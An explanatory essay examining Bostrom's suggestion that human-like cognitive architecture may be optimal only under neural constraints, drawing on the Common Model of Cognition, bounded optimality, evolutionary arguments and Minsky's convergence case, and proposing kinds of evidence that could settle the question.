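# Is a human-like cognitive architecture the most efficient design for machine intelligence?

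## What is the claim, and what do its terms mean?

A cognitive architecture is the fixed organisation of a mind or a machine: its parts, what each part does, and how the parts exchange information. Human beings all have much the same one. A person sees, remembers, talks, calculates and plans with a single brain, and cannot transfer any of these abilities to someone else. People who build intelligent machines can copy this arrangement or ignore it. If it is the most efficient way to organise intelligence on any material, machines organised differently will be less efficient. But if it is only the best arrangement that neurons allow, a different design may well be more efficient for machines.

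Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at the University of Oxford, raised the question in one paragraph of *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004). The paper attacks what he calls the Panglossian view, the belief that evolution, having led from simple replicators to creatures with language and reason, will go on leading somewhere good, whether it works through genes or through technology. His stated aim is to weaken confidence in this forecast and to recommend agnosticism, not to show that evolution will lead somewhere bad. The paragraph on human-like minds serves that aim and is not a proof that human minds are badly designed.

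### The Mindless Outsourcers

The paragraph comments on a story that begins with uploading. Technicians freeze a brain, slice it, scan the slices, and use software to reconstruct a map of the neurons, their connections and the strength of each connection. A large enough computer then runs the result as a program. Some people upload themselves and make many copies. Meanwhile, neuroscience and AI advance until engineers can isolate modules in an upload and connect them to modules from other uploads. A module is a part that performs one kind of task and exchanges only limited information with the rest.

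The modules may at first need training before they can communicate. Those that follow a common standard can work with more partners and are worth more, which encourages standardisation. If several standards survive, some modules specialise in translating between them. An upload that needs to do its accounts can now either maintain its own arithmetic skills or buy time from a company Bostrom calls Arithmetic-Modules Inc. It can hire a language module to put its thoughts into words. Eventually it can hire certified executive modules, which scan its goals and manage its affairs better than it could itself. Some uploads would rather do their own thinking, as some people like to grow their own vegetables, but they are less efficient and the others outcompete them over time. Bostrom worries that nothing conscious may be left at the end, but the process itself is what matters for the question of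 design.

It works only if the modules can do their jobs outside the minds they came from, and he concedes that efficiency may be highest when abilities come in packages of roughly human scope. A mathematics module might have to fit a particular language module, and both might have to fit a particular executive module, for the three to work together. For example, the mathematics module might output its results in a private format that only the language module developed alongside it can read. Tailoring means adjusting modules to one another in this way, which makes them work less well with others. If good performance depends heavily on tailoring, standard modules like those sold by Arithmetic-Modules Inc. would be nearly useless.

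Bostrom grants that a human-like cognitive architecture might be the most efficient design for machine intelligence, but he sees no compelling reason to be confident that it is. Human-type minds may be optimal only under the constraints of human neurology, and he names three changes that could make a different kind of mind optimal.

The first is the ability to copy modules at will. The second is the ability to send high-bandwidth signals between parts of different brains. *Machine Learning Futures 6* (2016), a review of Bostrom's later book, explains why this would be a large change. People compute far more than they can communicate, so most of their conclusions stay in their own heads, whereas a computer can share its results about as fast as it produces them. The third is the freedom to build architectures that biological neural networks cannot readily implement.

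Bostrom suggests that human-like minds might be replaced by single modules, vast colonies of modules, or minds about as complex as ours with a radically different architecture. Outsourcing explains how the first two might arise, but not the third, since a mind of that kind might be as self-contained as a person and outsource nothing. The third possibility depends only on the new freedom of design, so it would remain even if outsourcing were never advantageous.

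For the same reason, a defender of the human design needs more than the concession about tailoring. If tailoring is unavoidable, that is a reason for bundling, which means keeping many abilities inside one self-contained system instead of obtaining some of them from outside. But it is not a reason for the bundled system to resemble a human mind. A machine could have mathematics, language and executive modules that fit only one another, and still have ten executive modules or a far larger working memory than a human's.

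People who write about the future of AI still rely on similar premises. *Autarkic Agency Will Likely Migrate Upwards* (2026), an essay on how future AI minds might divide up their decisions, assumes that bandwidth grows dramatically, that AI minds lack the hard boundaries of human ones, and that they can merge and absorb one another. It also assumes that they keep some individuality and do not all merge into one super-mind. Bostrom's list of successors omits this intermediate condition, which seems at least as plausible as anything on the list. Because these are assumptions, the essay shows that the idea is still in use but adds no evidence for it.

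### What the book changed

Ten years later Bostrom rewrote the passage for chapter 11 of *Superintelligence* (2014), which is about worlds where many powers compete after machine intelligence arrives. He gave the companies new names (Gauss-Modules, Coleridge Conversations) and changed "uploads" to "emulations". The argument is recognisably the same, but several of the wording changes matter.

In the paper, the packages of abilities are "roughly human-equivalent", which could mean only that they are about as broad in scope as a person's. In the book, they "roughly match the cognitive architecture of a human mind". This claim is much more specific because it concerns internal organisation, and a system could match a person's scope while being organised nothing like a person.

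The book also adds four words in brackets, saying that human-like architectures may be optimal only within the constraints of human neurology, "or not at all". This gives three possible positions where the paper had two. The general-optimum hypothesis is that human-like organisation is the most efficient on any hardware, including machines. The neuron-only hypothesis is that it is the most efficient only for systems built from biological neurons. The third position is that it was never the best arrangement even for neurons, and that evolution stopped at something good enough. The added words remove the paper's unexamined assumption that the brain's organisation is at least the best one for neurons.

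The paper lists three changes, namely copying, bandwidth and new architectures, but the book keeps only the third. Bostrom argues there that architectures that could not be implemented well on biological neural networks open up new design space, and that the best designs in this larger space need not resemble familiar minds. He was still interested in copying, since the same chapter discusses at length how cheap it would be to copy an emulation. But a reader who knows only the book's paragraph will think the argument is about exotic designs, when two of the paper's three changes concern what one can do with ordinary modules once they are software.

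Finally, the book explicitly states a condition: the hobbyists lose out if resources flow, on balance, from less efficient participants in the economy to more efficient ones. In the paper, their defeat follows directly from their inefficiency. Adding the condition is an improvement, because an inefficient producer with a protected income can carry on indefinitely.

Bostrom is agnostic in both versions. In the book, he asks readers to "countenance the possibility" that human-like minds are not the optimum, and his statement that they would lack a niche depends on that possibility being true. Summaries tend to lose some of this. *Superintelligence 18*, a reading-group guide to that part of the chapter, reduces the outsourcing passage to one sentence, which says that in the long run artificial minds may outsource many parts of their thinking and become less distinct as individuals. It keeps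 the "may" but omits the case for the other side, which is that tailoring could make outsourcing unworkable.

### Cognitive architecture in cognitive science

Bostrom does not define "cognitive architecture", but the term has a settled use in cognitive science. Allen Newell, one of the founders of AI, argued that psychologists would not understand the mind by collecting good experiments and small theories, each about one effect. *Towards a Predictive Processing Implementation of the Common Model of Cognition* (2021) traces the field back to this argument. Researchers responded by writing theories of cognition as a whole in the form of computer programs, which can attempt the same tasks that experimenters give to people. A system's architecture is what stays fixed from task to task, while its content, meaning what it knows, may change by the minute.

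Soar is one such program. It treats a task as a problem space, a set of situations and the moves that lead from one to another, and it chooses moves by production rules of the form "if this holds, do that". Newell worked with John Laird and Paul Rosenbloom on its learning mechanism, called chunking. When Soar has worked something out, chunking turns the experience into a new rule, so that next time the system can act without repeating the work. ACT-R also uses rules, but *Toward an Integrated Cognitive–Ergonomic Architecture for Human–Machine Interaction* (2026) describes a second layer beneath them, in which numerical levels of activation govern what the system retrieves from memory and when it acts. A third program, Sigma, is closely related to Soar.

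In 2017, Laird, Christian Lebiere and Rosenbloom described what these three had in common as a "standard model of the mind", which most researchers now call the Common Model of Cognition. It has five components. Perceptual modules take in information from the environment, and motor modules act on it. Working memory holds what is currently active. Declarative long-term memory stores knowledge of the world, and procedural long-term memory evaluates possible actions and controls the flow of information. A cycle runs from perception into working memory, draws on the long-term memories, and ends in action. *A Novel Skill Modeling Approach* (2025) adds that cycles can run in parallel between components, and stresses the model's main claim that a mind is a set of separate modules with separate functions, not an undifferentiated pool of information.

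Some evidence suggests that the model describes people correctly. *Towards a Predictive Processing Implementation of the Common Model of Cognition* reports that brain scans of 200 participants doing seven different tasks showed patterns of correlated activity across brain areas that fit the model's modules and their connections. A good fit helps to establish how human cognition is organised, but not whether another organisation would do the same tasks with fewer resources.

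The standard model of the mind is also unfinished. Chella, Frixione and Lieto (2018), in *Representational Issues in the Debate on the Standard Model of the Mind*, point out that Soar, ACT-R and Sigma all include declarative memory but make different assumptions about how it represents its contents, and that current architectures have trouble with this. They recommend conceptual spaces, Peter Gärdenfors's framework for representing concepts geometrically. Laird, Lebiere, Rosenbloom and Andrea Stocco have also proposed extending the model with metacognition, a system's monitoring of its own thinking, a proposal cited in *Nested Episodic State Topology (NEST)* (2026). Other architectures have different starting points. LIDA, for instance, builds on attention and on the theory that the mind broadcasts selected information to all its parts through a "global workspace".

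The Common Model creates a difficulty for Bostrom's Mindless Outsourcers scenario that his prose conceals. Each of his modules covers a skill, such as arithmetic, language or running one's life. The Common Model has no arithmetic module. A person doing long multiplication would presumably retrieve the times table from declarative memory and the method from procedural memory, and hold the carried digits in working memory. All three memories serve every other subject as well. If people are built like that, someone trying to remove arithmetic from an uploaded mind would find it spread across the whole architecture. This does not refute the scenario, because Bostrom allows for training and nothing prevents a company from building an arithmetic module from scratch. It does mean that Bostrom and cognitive scientists use "module" for different divisions of the mind.

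An architecture also differs from a list of abilities, although both are often described in the same words. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, divides general intelligence into ten faculties, including perception, memory, reasoning, metacognition and executive functions, and proposes testing AI systems against a sample of adults on each. It defines every faculty by what a system can accomplish and deliberately leaves open how the system does it. A machine could therefore match the median adult on all ten even if nothing inside it resembled the Common Model. Burnell and colleagues think some aspects of human cognition will probably prove irrelevant to artificial systems, and they expect to find processes in machines that people lack.

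### Five features of human-like organisation

Asking whether human-like organisation is best requires saying which features make an organisation human-like. The debate is mostly about five of them.

1. Specialised parts work under executive control: something sets goals, directs attention and stops one activity in favour of another.
2. Deliberate thought passes through a narrow serial channel. Working memory is small, and a person can attend to few things at once.
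3. There are separate memory systems, at least one for facts and one for skills, and they go on learning throughout life.
4. The system learns from little data, by comparison with what a machine typically receives.
5. All the abilities sit together in one individual, and nobody can copy its contents into another.

The first three features come, more or less, from the Common Model. It divides the mind into parts, gives procedural memory control over the flow of information, holds what is currently in use in working memory, and has two long-term stores. The other two features come from outside it. The fourth, learning from little data, describes performance rather than layout. It is on the list because people often cite it as an advantage of the human layout, though whether the layout is responsible is an empirical question. The Common Model takes the fifth for granted, because the model describes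 a single agent with its own senses and limbs.

Bostrom's three changes affect these features unequally. Copying directly undermines the fifth. Bandwidth between brains does too, and it also removes some of the reason for the second, since a mind with a wide channel to other minds has less need to pass everything through a narrow one. New architectures could in principle change any of the five. Tailoring protects only the bundling half of the fifth, because a tightly tailored bundle of software can still be copied whole as easily as any other file.

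The features are also separable, so a system can resemble the human mind to a greater or lesser degree. A large company has specialised departments under an executive, and it keeps its archives apart from the papers in current use. But it can replace its accountants without replacing its lawyers, and no person can replace one part of the mind in that way. A company is therefore human-like in the first and third features on this list but not in the fifth. The best machine might keep two of the features and drop three, so a single verdict on "the human architecture" may be the wrong thing to look for.

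### Required, optimal, competitive

People who defend human-like organisation may be defending any of three claims, and evidence that settles one can leave the others untouched.

The strongest version of the claim is that a system without human-like organisation could not do the tasks at all. A single counterexample would refute it. This claim is easily confused with a more reasonable one about abilities. Burnell and colleagues, for example, hypothesise that a system with a serious weakness in any of their ten faculties will fail at some real-world tasks that most people can manage. This may well be true, and it implies that a general system needs something that functions as memory, but not that it needs two long-term stores and a small buffer.

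A weaker claim is that human-like organisation is optimal, meaning that other designs can do the same tasks but none does them as well with the same resources. One working machine of a different design does not refute this. A critic has to compare it with a human-like design given equal resources. A defender has a harder job, because "best" is a comparison with every possible design, and engineers have built very few of them. Bostrom's paragraph is about this weaker claim, and the difficulty of establishing it is one good reason for his agnosticism.

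The weakest claim is that human-like organisation is competitive, meaning good enough to remain in use alongside rival designs. If human-like organisation is required, it is optimal by default because it has no rivals, and if it is optimal, it is competitive wherever efficiency decides which designs are used. The reverse implications do not hold. For example, a competitive design may be well short of the best.

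Bostrom reasons that the best designs may be unlike human minds, and so there might be no niche for minds like ours. This inference needs a premise about how harsh the competition is, which the book's condition about the flow of resources partly supplies. Without such a premise, someone could accept that human-like minds are second-best but deny that they will disappear.

### Efficient at what, and per unit of what?

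Efficiency is performance on a stated set of tasks per unit of a stated resource. The word has no definite meaning unless both the tasks and the resource are specified, because changing either can change which of two designs is more efficient.

Two imaginary machines solve the same thousand problems equally well. The first draws 20 watts and takes ten hours, so it uses 0.2 kilowatt-hours. The second draws 1,000 watts and takes half an hour, so it uses 0.5. The first is two and a half times as efficient in energy, and the second is twenty times as efficient in time. Which is better overall depends on the prices of energy and time. At 20 cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity costs 4 cents for the slow machine and 10 cents for the fast one. The fast machine is therefore cheaper overall if each hour of delay costs more than about 0.6 cents, as it does for almost any commercial purpose. For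 a machine that has to run for years on a small battery, the slow design could well be better.

Digital minds do face this trade-off. Bostrom remarks in a note to *Superintelligence* that the highest computing speeds will be possible only by sacrificing power efficiency. Burnell and colleagues measure response speed separately from their ten faculties, partly because it depends on hardware and networks as well as on thinking. They observe that a system that fixes a bug in one minute is likely to be far more useful than one that takes six hours. An evaluation that counted only correct answers would rate the two systems the same.

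Bostrom never says which resource he has in mind. But in his story uploads buy, sell and go bankrupt, so efficiency must be something like the value of an upload's work per unit of money it spends. This is a reasonable choice for a paper about competition. A neuroscientist might instead mean how much the brain does with little energy, and a psychologist might mean how few examples a child needs to learn. Energy and data are only two of the expenses, so a design could be unbeatable in its use of both and still lose in Bostrom's economy if both were cheap there and delay was expensive.

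The choice of tasks matters as much. If every task is arithmetic, a standalone arithmetic module will beat any general mind, because the general mind must also maintain abilities that arithmetic doesn't use, such as vision and conversation. If the tasks are varied and unpredictable, a system that already has all the necessary abilities may do better, because it doesn't have to find another system for each task and explain the task to it. Economists have studied a closely related problem since Ronald Coase asked in 1937 why firms exist. Bostrom refers to Coase in a footnote but doesn't pursue the idea.

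A system's measured efficiency depends on where we draw its boundary, because the boundary determines which resources we count. Burnell and colleagues recommend testing an AI system as a whole, including its built-in tools. They acknowledge that this can make a system count as more intelligent because it has a tool, as if a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator. The boundary matters even more for efficiency. An upload that sends its arithmetic to an outside service looks very efficient if we count only what runs on its own hardware, but much less so if we include the service's computers and the work of translating between the two. We also have to decide how to count training. A person's education serves only that person, whereas a machine's training can be spread over every copy. A design that takes enormous resources to train may therefore use the fewest resources per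 copy, even with training included.

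## Why might the best design change when the limits of neurons are lifted?

Bostrom's suggestion that human-type minds may be optimal only for neurons rests on a simple fact about optimisation. Imagine a list of every mind that neurons could form, with the best one marked. Now add the minds that become possible with copying, faster links or new materials. The best entry on the longer list is at least as good as the best on the shorter one, because the old winner is still there. In symbols, if N is the set of neural designs, L is a larger set that contains N, and V(d) is the value of a design d, then

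max V(d) over L ≥ max V(d) over N.

Lifting a limit allows new designs, but the best design stays the same if none of them beats it. A limit is binding if removing it changes which design is best. For example, a speed limit of 70 miles an hour binds the driver of a sports car but not the driver of a tractor that can only do 25.

Even when new hardware makes no new designs possible, it can still change which design is best by changing the resources each one needs. A brain can already have long connections between distant regions, but they take up space and energy. If long connections need little of either, designs that use many of them compare better with the alternatives.

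### A worked example

Suppose a designer has only one decision to make, namely what share of a system's connections should run between distant parts instead of between neighbours. Call this share x. Long-range connections help distant parts to exchange information, but each additional one helps less than the last, and all of them cost wiring. Let the value of the system be

V = 10x − 5x² − cx,

where c is the cost of wiring. The first term is the benefit, the second makes the benefit taper off, and the third is the bill. The slope of V is 10 − 10x − c, which is zero when x = 1 − c/10, so that is the best share. The numbers are illustrative and do not describe any real brain.

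| Wiring cost c | Best x | Value of the best design | Value of the old design (x = 0.4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.4 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 1.25 | 1.20 |
| 1 | 0.9 | 4.05 | 2.80 |

When the penalty for wiring is 6, the best design has 40 per cent long-range connections. When the penalty falls to 1, that design becomes three and a half times as valuable, but a design with 90 per cent long-range connections is better still. Similarly, a human-like mind could work much better on a computer than in a brain and still not be the best design for a computer.

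A slightly better kind of neuron would give little reason to redesign the mind, because the loss from keeping the old design grows faster than the fall in cost. Keeping the old design loses only 0.05 when the cost falls from 6 to 5, but 1.25 when it falls from 6 to 1, so a fall five times as large leads to a loss twenty-five times as large.

Now suppose x also cannot exceed 0.95. At a wiring cost of 1 the best share is 0.9, so removing this cap changes nothing. But a cap that has no effect at one wiring cost can limit the design at another. A cap of 0.5 makes no difference when the wiring cost is 6. If the wiring cost then falls to 1 and the cap stays, the best available design has a share of 0.5 and is worth 3.25 instead of 4.05. Someone who removed the limits one at a time, putting each back before trying the next, would conclude that the cap never mattered. Copying, bandwidth and new architectures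 may interact in the same way.

The argument about the longer list assumes that every old design is still on it and needs no more time or energy than before, which isn't guaranteed. A computer can in principle simulate neurons, but the simulation takes time and energy, so a design that is efficient in neurons may not be efficient in silicon. The human-like design could then stop being the most efficient even if nobody had invented a better one, because it suits silicon less well.

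### The best program for a given machine

A precise definition of efficiency therefore has to take into account the machine an agent runs on. *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (Russell and Subramanian, 1995) gives such a definition for artificial intelligence. Russell and Subramanian objected to the usual ideal, perfect rationality, which requires an agent to take the action with the highest expected value at every moment. No real chess computer can do this. A program that searched every line to the end of the game would run out of time long before it found the right move.

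Their remedy is to look for the best program instead of the best action. A program is bounded-optimal if it solves

l* = argmax V(l, M, E) over all l in L(M).

Here M is the machine, L(M) is the set of programs it can run, E is a set of environments with a probability for each, and V is the expected value of what happens when program l runs on M in those environments. "Argmax" means the program that makes V largest. At least one program always meets this standard, which isn't true of perfect rationality. A program is bounded-optimal only for a particular M and E.

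Russell and Subramanian give an example of three procedures that answer the same question. The first takes 2 seconds and gives an answer of quality 0.2, the second takes 5 seconds for a quality of 0.5, and the third takes 7 seconds for a quality of 0.7. They prove that if the deadline is fixed and known, the best program is the best procedure that finishes in time. With a deadline of six seconds, that is the second procedure. On a machine twice as fast, the third procedure takes 3.5 seconds and becomes the best. On a machine ten times as fast, the third is still the best because there is nothing better to run, so speed no longer limits the choice.

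Sanmay Das, a computer scientist then at the University of California, San Diego, identifies two difficulties with bounded optimality. It is not obvious which problems a designer should expect the agent to face, and even when this is settled, finding the best program is usually intractable. Proving that the human design is best would require such a search, which people can carry out only for agents as simple as the mail-sorting machine that Russell and Subramanian use to illustrate their theory.

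Partly for this reason, they also define a looser standard, asymptotic bounded optimality. A program meets it if, for some fixed number k, the program running on a machine k times as fast or as large does at least as well as any rival does on the original machine, in all sufficiently complex environments. They speculate that such designs should stay good over fairly wide changes in a machine's speed and size, as long as the machine is neither tiny nor powerful enough to compute ideal decisions.

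If they are right, a defender of the general-optimum hypothesis can argue that human organisation would still be the best design on faster hardware. This argument has two weaknesses. First, faster hardware only speeds up existing operations, whereas copying skills or linking minds directly adds operations that brains do not have. Second, the number k may be large enough to matter commercially. Russell and Subramanian construct a "universal" program that works under many kinds of time pressure, but their guarantee requires a machine at least four times as fast. A factor of four matters to a company whose rivals need only a quarter as many computers, even if a theorist can ignore it.

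### Is there a best design for every task?

The definition of bounded optimality also depends on E, the set of environments. This dependence can't be removed by finding a design that is best at everything, at least if every possible problem counts equally. In the best-known "no free lunch" theorems, published in 1997, David Wolpert and William Macready proved that under this assumption, any two search methods that never repeat a test do equally well on average after the same number of tests.

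For example, a program might see three cards, each red or black, and have to guess the colour of a fourth. Four cards can form sixteen sequences, and once the first three are known, two remain possible, one ending in red and one in black. If all sixteen sequences are equally likely, every strategy is right half the time, even one that always guesses the opposite of what the evidence seems to suggest.

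The theorem doesn't rule out one general intelligence being better than another, though it is often taken to, because the world is not a uniform mixture of all possible worlds. Objects tend to stay where they are, and yesterday's events are usually some guide to today's. A mind that exploits these regularities will beat one that doesn't in any environment that people or machines are likely to encounter. A design could therefore be the best for all realistic tasks, which is all the general-optimum hypothesis requires, even if it isn't the best for all conceivable ones.

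The theorem also counts tests, not the computation needed to choose them. By its measure, two programs that make the same guesses are equal, even if one is less efficient because it uses twice as much electricity. So "no free lunch" refutes an extreme claim that few people would make, and it gives no reason to think that the best design for realistic tasks is unlike a human mind. But the best design does depend on which tasks are common, and those in a future machine economy may differ from the ones that shaped human beings.

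### Was the human mind ever the best that neurons could do?

We have assumed so far that the human mind ranks first on the original list of neural designs. Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, offer a method for investigating this assumption. They adapt bounded optimality to people by replacing "all programs the machine can run" with "all biologically feasible minds". Such a mind has a limited set of basic operations. It can count and recall, for instance, but it cannot simply apply Bayes' theorem, the formula for revising probabilities given new evidence. Each operation takes time, and the world keeps changing while the mind deliberates. The best mental shortcut for a particular decision is the one with the highest expected value after a deduction for the time and effort it uses.

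This method can show that an apparent error is a sensible use of limited mental effort. When people estimate a number, they tend to start from an initial guess and stop adjusting too soon, which psychologists call anchoring. Many anchoring effects are what one would expect from someone who stops when the extra accuracy no longer justifies the effort of adjusting further. However, in experiments where people judge which way a cloud of dots is moving and earn rewards for correct answers, they gather more evidence than the reward-maximising rule requires. Lieder and Griffiths themselves say that it is too early to know how resource-rational people are.

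The method also has a weakness as a test of optimality. If a model's predictions fail, the researcher may revise the assumed limits and try again. This is a sensible way to discover how the mind works, but nearly any behaviour is optimal under some set of limits. A good fit therefore proves little unless somebody has measured the limits independently, which Lieder and Griffiths recognise as an important task for future work. Even a perfect result would show only that people make the best use of the mental equipment they have, not whether better equipment was possible, which is the question that matters most for architecture.

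Bostrom and Sandberg (2008), in *The Wisdom of Nature*, approach that question through human enhancement, such as drugs or genetic changes that would improve memory. They begin with the "evolutionary optimality challenge", which is to explain why, if a change would be an improvement, we have not already evolved to have it. If there is no good explanation, the change probably has a hidden drawback. They describe three kinds of good explanation.

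The first reason is that the trade-offs have changed. The brain makes up about 2 per cent of the body's mass but uses about 20 per cent of its energy, and in newborns the share is about 60 per cent. The birth canal limits the size of a baby's head. A larger or busier brain would have needed food that our ancestors often didn't have and made childbirth more dangerous, but people with plentiful food and modern obstetrics could support one.

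The second reason is value discordance, meaning that what helps an organism to leave descendants may not be what we want from it. Bostrom and Sandberg give the example of mathematical ability, which may be worth having even if it would never have helped anyone have more children. The discordance is larger for machines, because their owners want them to do work, and natural selection never rewarded most kinds of work that people now pay for.

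The third is evolutionary restrictions: evolution could not produce the trait at all, got stuck, or ran out of time. Living cells cannot make diamond, for example, because adding a pair of carbon atoms to a diamond surface takes about twenty times the energy released by the reaction that powers most enzymes. Evolution probably could not produce high-performance silicon chips either. It gets stuck when every small change reduces fitness, even though a large one would increase it. This may have happened with the appendix. Losing it would probably have improved our ancestors' chances of survival, but a smaller appendix gets infected more easily, so evolution could not shrink it away gradually. Evolution can also run out of time because selection is slow. A mutation that raises fitness by 0.1 per cent takes about 9,200 generations, or 230,000 years, to spread from one person in ten thousand to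 half the population.

Bostrom and Sandberg's heuristic extends easily to machine design, though they do not apply it there themselves. Machines operate under different conditions, serve different goals and are made of different materials, so all three kinds of explanation for why an evolved design might not be best could apply. The fact that evolution arrived at this design is therefore poor evidence that it is best for a computer.

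These objections are much weaker against the neuron-only hypothesis. Changed trade-offs and value discordance don't affect it if it concerns the tasks and conditions of our ancestors, and evolution's inability to make silicon chips is irrelevant because the hypothesis already assumes neurons. Evolution's slowness may explain the imperfections of recent abilities such as reading, but it is a poor explanation for the general layout of the brain, most of which is far older than 230,000 years. Evolution may still have got stuck with an inferior layout, because the older a feature is, the more other features are likely to depend on it, which makes it harder to change.

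Gary Marcus, a psychologist, argues in *Kluge* (2008) that the human mind is a kluge, a clumsy arrangement that works well enough. He thinks it became one because evolution cannot scrap an organ and start again, so new systems accumulate on top of old ones. His best example is memory. A computer stores each item at a known address and can reliably return to it. Human memory has no such addresses and depends on cues and context, which is why people who have used the same car park all week can forget where they parked today. Marcus points out that a search engine combines the two approaches, finding records by cues but storing them at fixed addresses.

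Marcus's comparison with computer memory is a good argument against the general-optimum hypothesis, because it describes a better memory that engineers can build. It is a weaker argument about neurons. To show that evolution got stuck, Marcus would need to describe a better memory that neurons could implement with similar resources, and a computer's memory doesn't meet that requirement. Reliable addresses may take a lot of resources to implement in living tissue. Lieder and Griffiths cite his book among those that call people irrational too soon. Their caution seems right, but it doesn't show that the mind is optimal. Nobody has produced a neural design that is clearly better than the human one or shown that none exists.

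### Minsky's case for convergence

If the limits that matter were the same for every thinking thing, the best design for neurons would be close to the best design for machines. The best-known argument of this type is in Marvin Minsky's *Communication with Alien Intelligence* (1985). Minsky, a pioneer of AI, argued that we could probably talk to intelligent aliens because they would think much as we do. He reasoned that every problem-solver has limited space, time and materials, and so needs efficient ways to represent its situation and work with those representations.

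Minsky gives two reasons to expect these ways to be similar. The first is economy. There are about a quadrillion (2 to the power of 50) ways to select features from a scene that has 50 of them. A mind that treated each selection as a separate thing would never meet the same thing twice, so it could not learn from experience. Dividing the scene into objects solves this problem, because the features of an object tend to stay together. Thinking in terms of causes also helps, because it singles out the few features worth acting on. He expects aliens to have subgoals, descriptions in terms of parts, symbols for causes, memories, a way of allocating scarce resources, planning, and enough self-awareness to look after themselves.

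Minsky's second reason is what he calls sparseness, the idea that when simple processes produce similar results, those results tend to be identical. He and his student Daniel Bobrow ran the first few thousand Turing machines, which are minimal imaginary computers, in order of complexity. Most stopped, erased their data or got stuck in loops. The few that did anything interesting all counted, by repeatedly making a string of symbols longer by one. Minsky concludes that any process that starts with simple programs and works upwards will find arithmetic before any rival to it. He suspects the same is true of objects, causes and goals, though arithmetic is the only case he works through.

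This is a serious challenge to Bostrom, because computers also have limited space, time and materials. But sparseness explains why a search finds certain ideas early, and those ideas need not be the best. Minsky relies on the claim that they are easy to evolve and have no easily evolved alternatives, whereas engineers who start from existing minds and machines can reach designs that would be very hard to evolve from nothing. Minsky himself calls his arguments "very weak", says they may hold only for fairly early stages of mental evolution, and admits that sparseness must fail once things become complicated enough to have many variations. His arguments may therefore not extend from counting to a whole cognitive architecture, which is far more complicated.

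Minsky's seven items, like the ten faculties of Burnell and colleagues, are mostly functions, so they don't specify how a mind should be organised. If Minsky is right, machines will resemble us in what they have to do but may differ in most of the distinctive features of human organisation.

### Universal limits and biological ones

Minsky's argument also depends on treating a limit as the same whatever its size. Distance, energy and space limit every physical system, but to enormously different degrees.

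| Limit | Human brain | Machine |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of signals | About 100 metres per second in the fastest nerve fibres | Up to the speed of light |
| Energy | What the body can spare from its food | What the owner can buy and cool |
| Size | A baby's head must fit through the birth canal | A building, or several |
| Copying a skill | Each person must learn it afresh | A copy of the software is enough |
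| Very large problems with no known short cut | Exact solution infeasible | Exact solution infeasible |

Signnormally takes longer to travel farther in both brains and machines, but this shared limit need not lead to the same design, because it can be much weaker in machines. A signal in a fast nerve fibre travels about ten centimetres in a millisecond, while light in a vacuum travels about 300 kilometres. A machine could therefore spread over a small country before the delay between its parts matched the delay between the two sides of a head. Similarly, the wiring cost in the worked example is never zero, but the best share of long-range connections more than doubles when that cost falls from 6 to 1.

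The inability to copy skills is a biological limit that software doesn't have. Other limits apply to every machine. Some problems get harder so quickly as they grow that no hardware will ever solve large cases exactly, so we should expect any intelligent system to use approximations and break problems into parts. Every system also faces some time pressure, because the world keeps changing while it thinks, and has limited evidence about the future.

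Human attention is probably selective partly for reasons that apply to any intelligent system and partly because of biology. Lieder and Griffiths report an estimate that only about 1 per cent of the brain's neurons can be highly active at once, because signals between neurons use so much energy, and a suggestion that this limit forces the brain to attend selectively. A machine with more energy could attend to much more at once, though it would still have to ignore something because no machine can examine everything.

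Minsky's reasons for dividing problems into parts are similarly mixed. Division makes a problem intelligible. It also suits animals because every computer in an animal's brain burdens it in "clumsiness and nourishment", so the animal is better off applying one set of machinery to each part in turn. The first reason applies to any machine, but the second is much weaker when extra machinery adds little burden, because a system with enough of it might work on all the independent parts at the same time.

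Some limits that look biological may be more general. People are bad at doing two demanding things at once, and Lieder and Griffiths describe research suggesting that this happens when the two tasks compete for the same internal representations, and that sharing representations is worthwhile because what the mind learns in one task can speed up another. An artificial network that learned in the same way would face the same trade-off, even if it ran faster than neurons do. Unlike a brain, though, it could copy itself after learning and give each task to a separate copy.

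## What evidence could tell a general optimum from a merely biological one?

Testing Bostrom's suggestion means choosing between the general-optimum hypothesis, the neuron-only hypothesis and the never-optimal hypothesis (that human-like organisation was never the best, even for neurons). All three are compatible with human minds working well, so we can't use that to choose between them. We need observations that are likely if one hypothesis is true and unlikely if another is.

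Six kinds of evidence might help distinguish a general optimum from a merely biological one. One is a matched-budget comparison, in which researchers give two designs the same data, computation and tuning effort and measure which does better.

| Evidence | General-optimum | Neuron-only | Never-optimal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulations with a biological limit switched on or off | The human-like feature does best either way | It does best with the limit on, but not with it off | Something else does best even with the limit on |
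| Separate evolution of intelligence in animals | Distant lineages arrive at the same organisation | Distant lineages arrive at the same organisation | Organisation depends on ancestry |
| Unplanned human-like structure in trained networks | It grows as networks improve, whatever the data | It appears where networks share human limits, tasks or data | It appears mainly where networks copy it from human data |
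| Matched-budget comparisons | The human-like design wins or ties | Another design wins on machines | Another design wins even under neuron-like limits |
| Automated architecture search | Searches from different starting points end at human-like designs | They end there only if the search imposes neuron-like costs | They end elsewhere even then |
| Survival in a competitive market | Human-like designs hold their ground | They lose ground where efficiency decides | They lose ground where efficiency decides |

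Evidence from animals cannot separate the general-optimum hypothesis from the neuron-only hypothesis, because every animal brain consists of neurons. If octopuses, crows and people all turned out to have the same cognitive architecture, we would have a reason to think it suits neurons, but we would know no more about silicon than before. A market in machines would test designs on silicon but not on neurons, so if human-like designs failed there, we could not tell whether they had ever been the best for neurons.

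The most informative tests vary one biological limit and hold everything else constant. A researcher also has to lift limits in combination, because they can interact, and test each of the five features of human-like organisation separately, because a system could have some without the others.

### Refuting optimality and supporting it

A single machine can refute a claim of optimality if it does the same tasks as the human-like design using less of the stated resource. A chess program that uses less energy than a grandmaster does not meet this condition, because it matches only one of the grandmaster's abilities.

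Showing that a design is optimal requires ruling out every possible rival. Mathematicians can sometimes do this by proving a lower bound, a minimum amount of work that every design must do. Suppose a program has to sort four items by comparing two at a time. There are 24 possible orders, and each comparison has two possible results, so four comparisons can distinguish at most 2⁴ = 16 orders, which is too few to sort the items every time. A known method always succeeds with five comparisons, so it is the best possible. But the proof applies only to programs that work by comparing pairs, and a machine with some other basic operation might do better. Similarly, a design proven optimal for neurons might not be optimal for minds that can be copied or directly linked.

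Nobody has proved a comparable bound for a whole cognitive architecture. One obstacle is that nobody can specify everything a mind has to do as exactly as "put four items in order".

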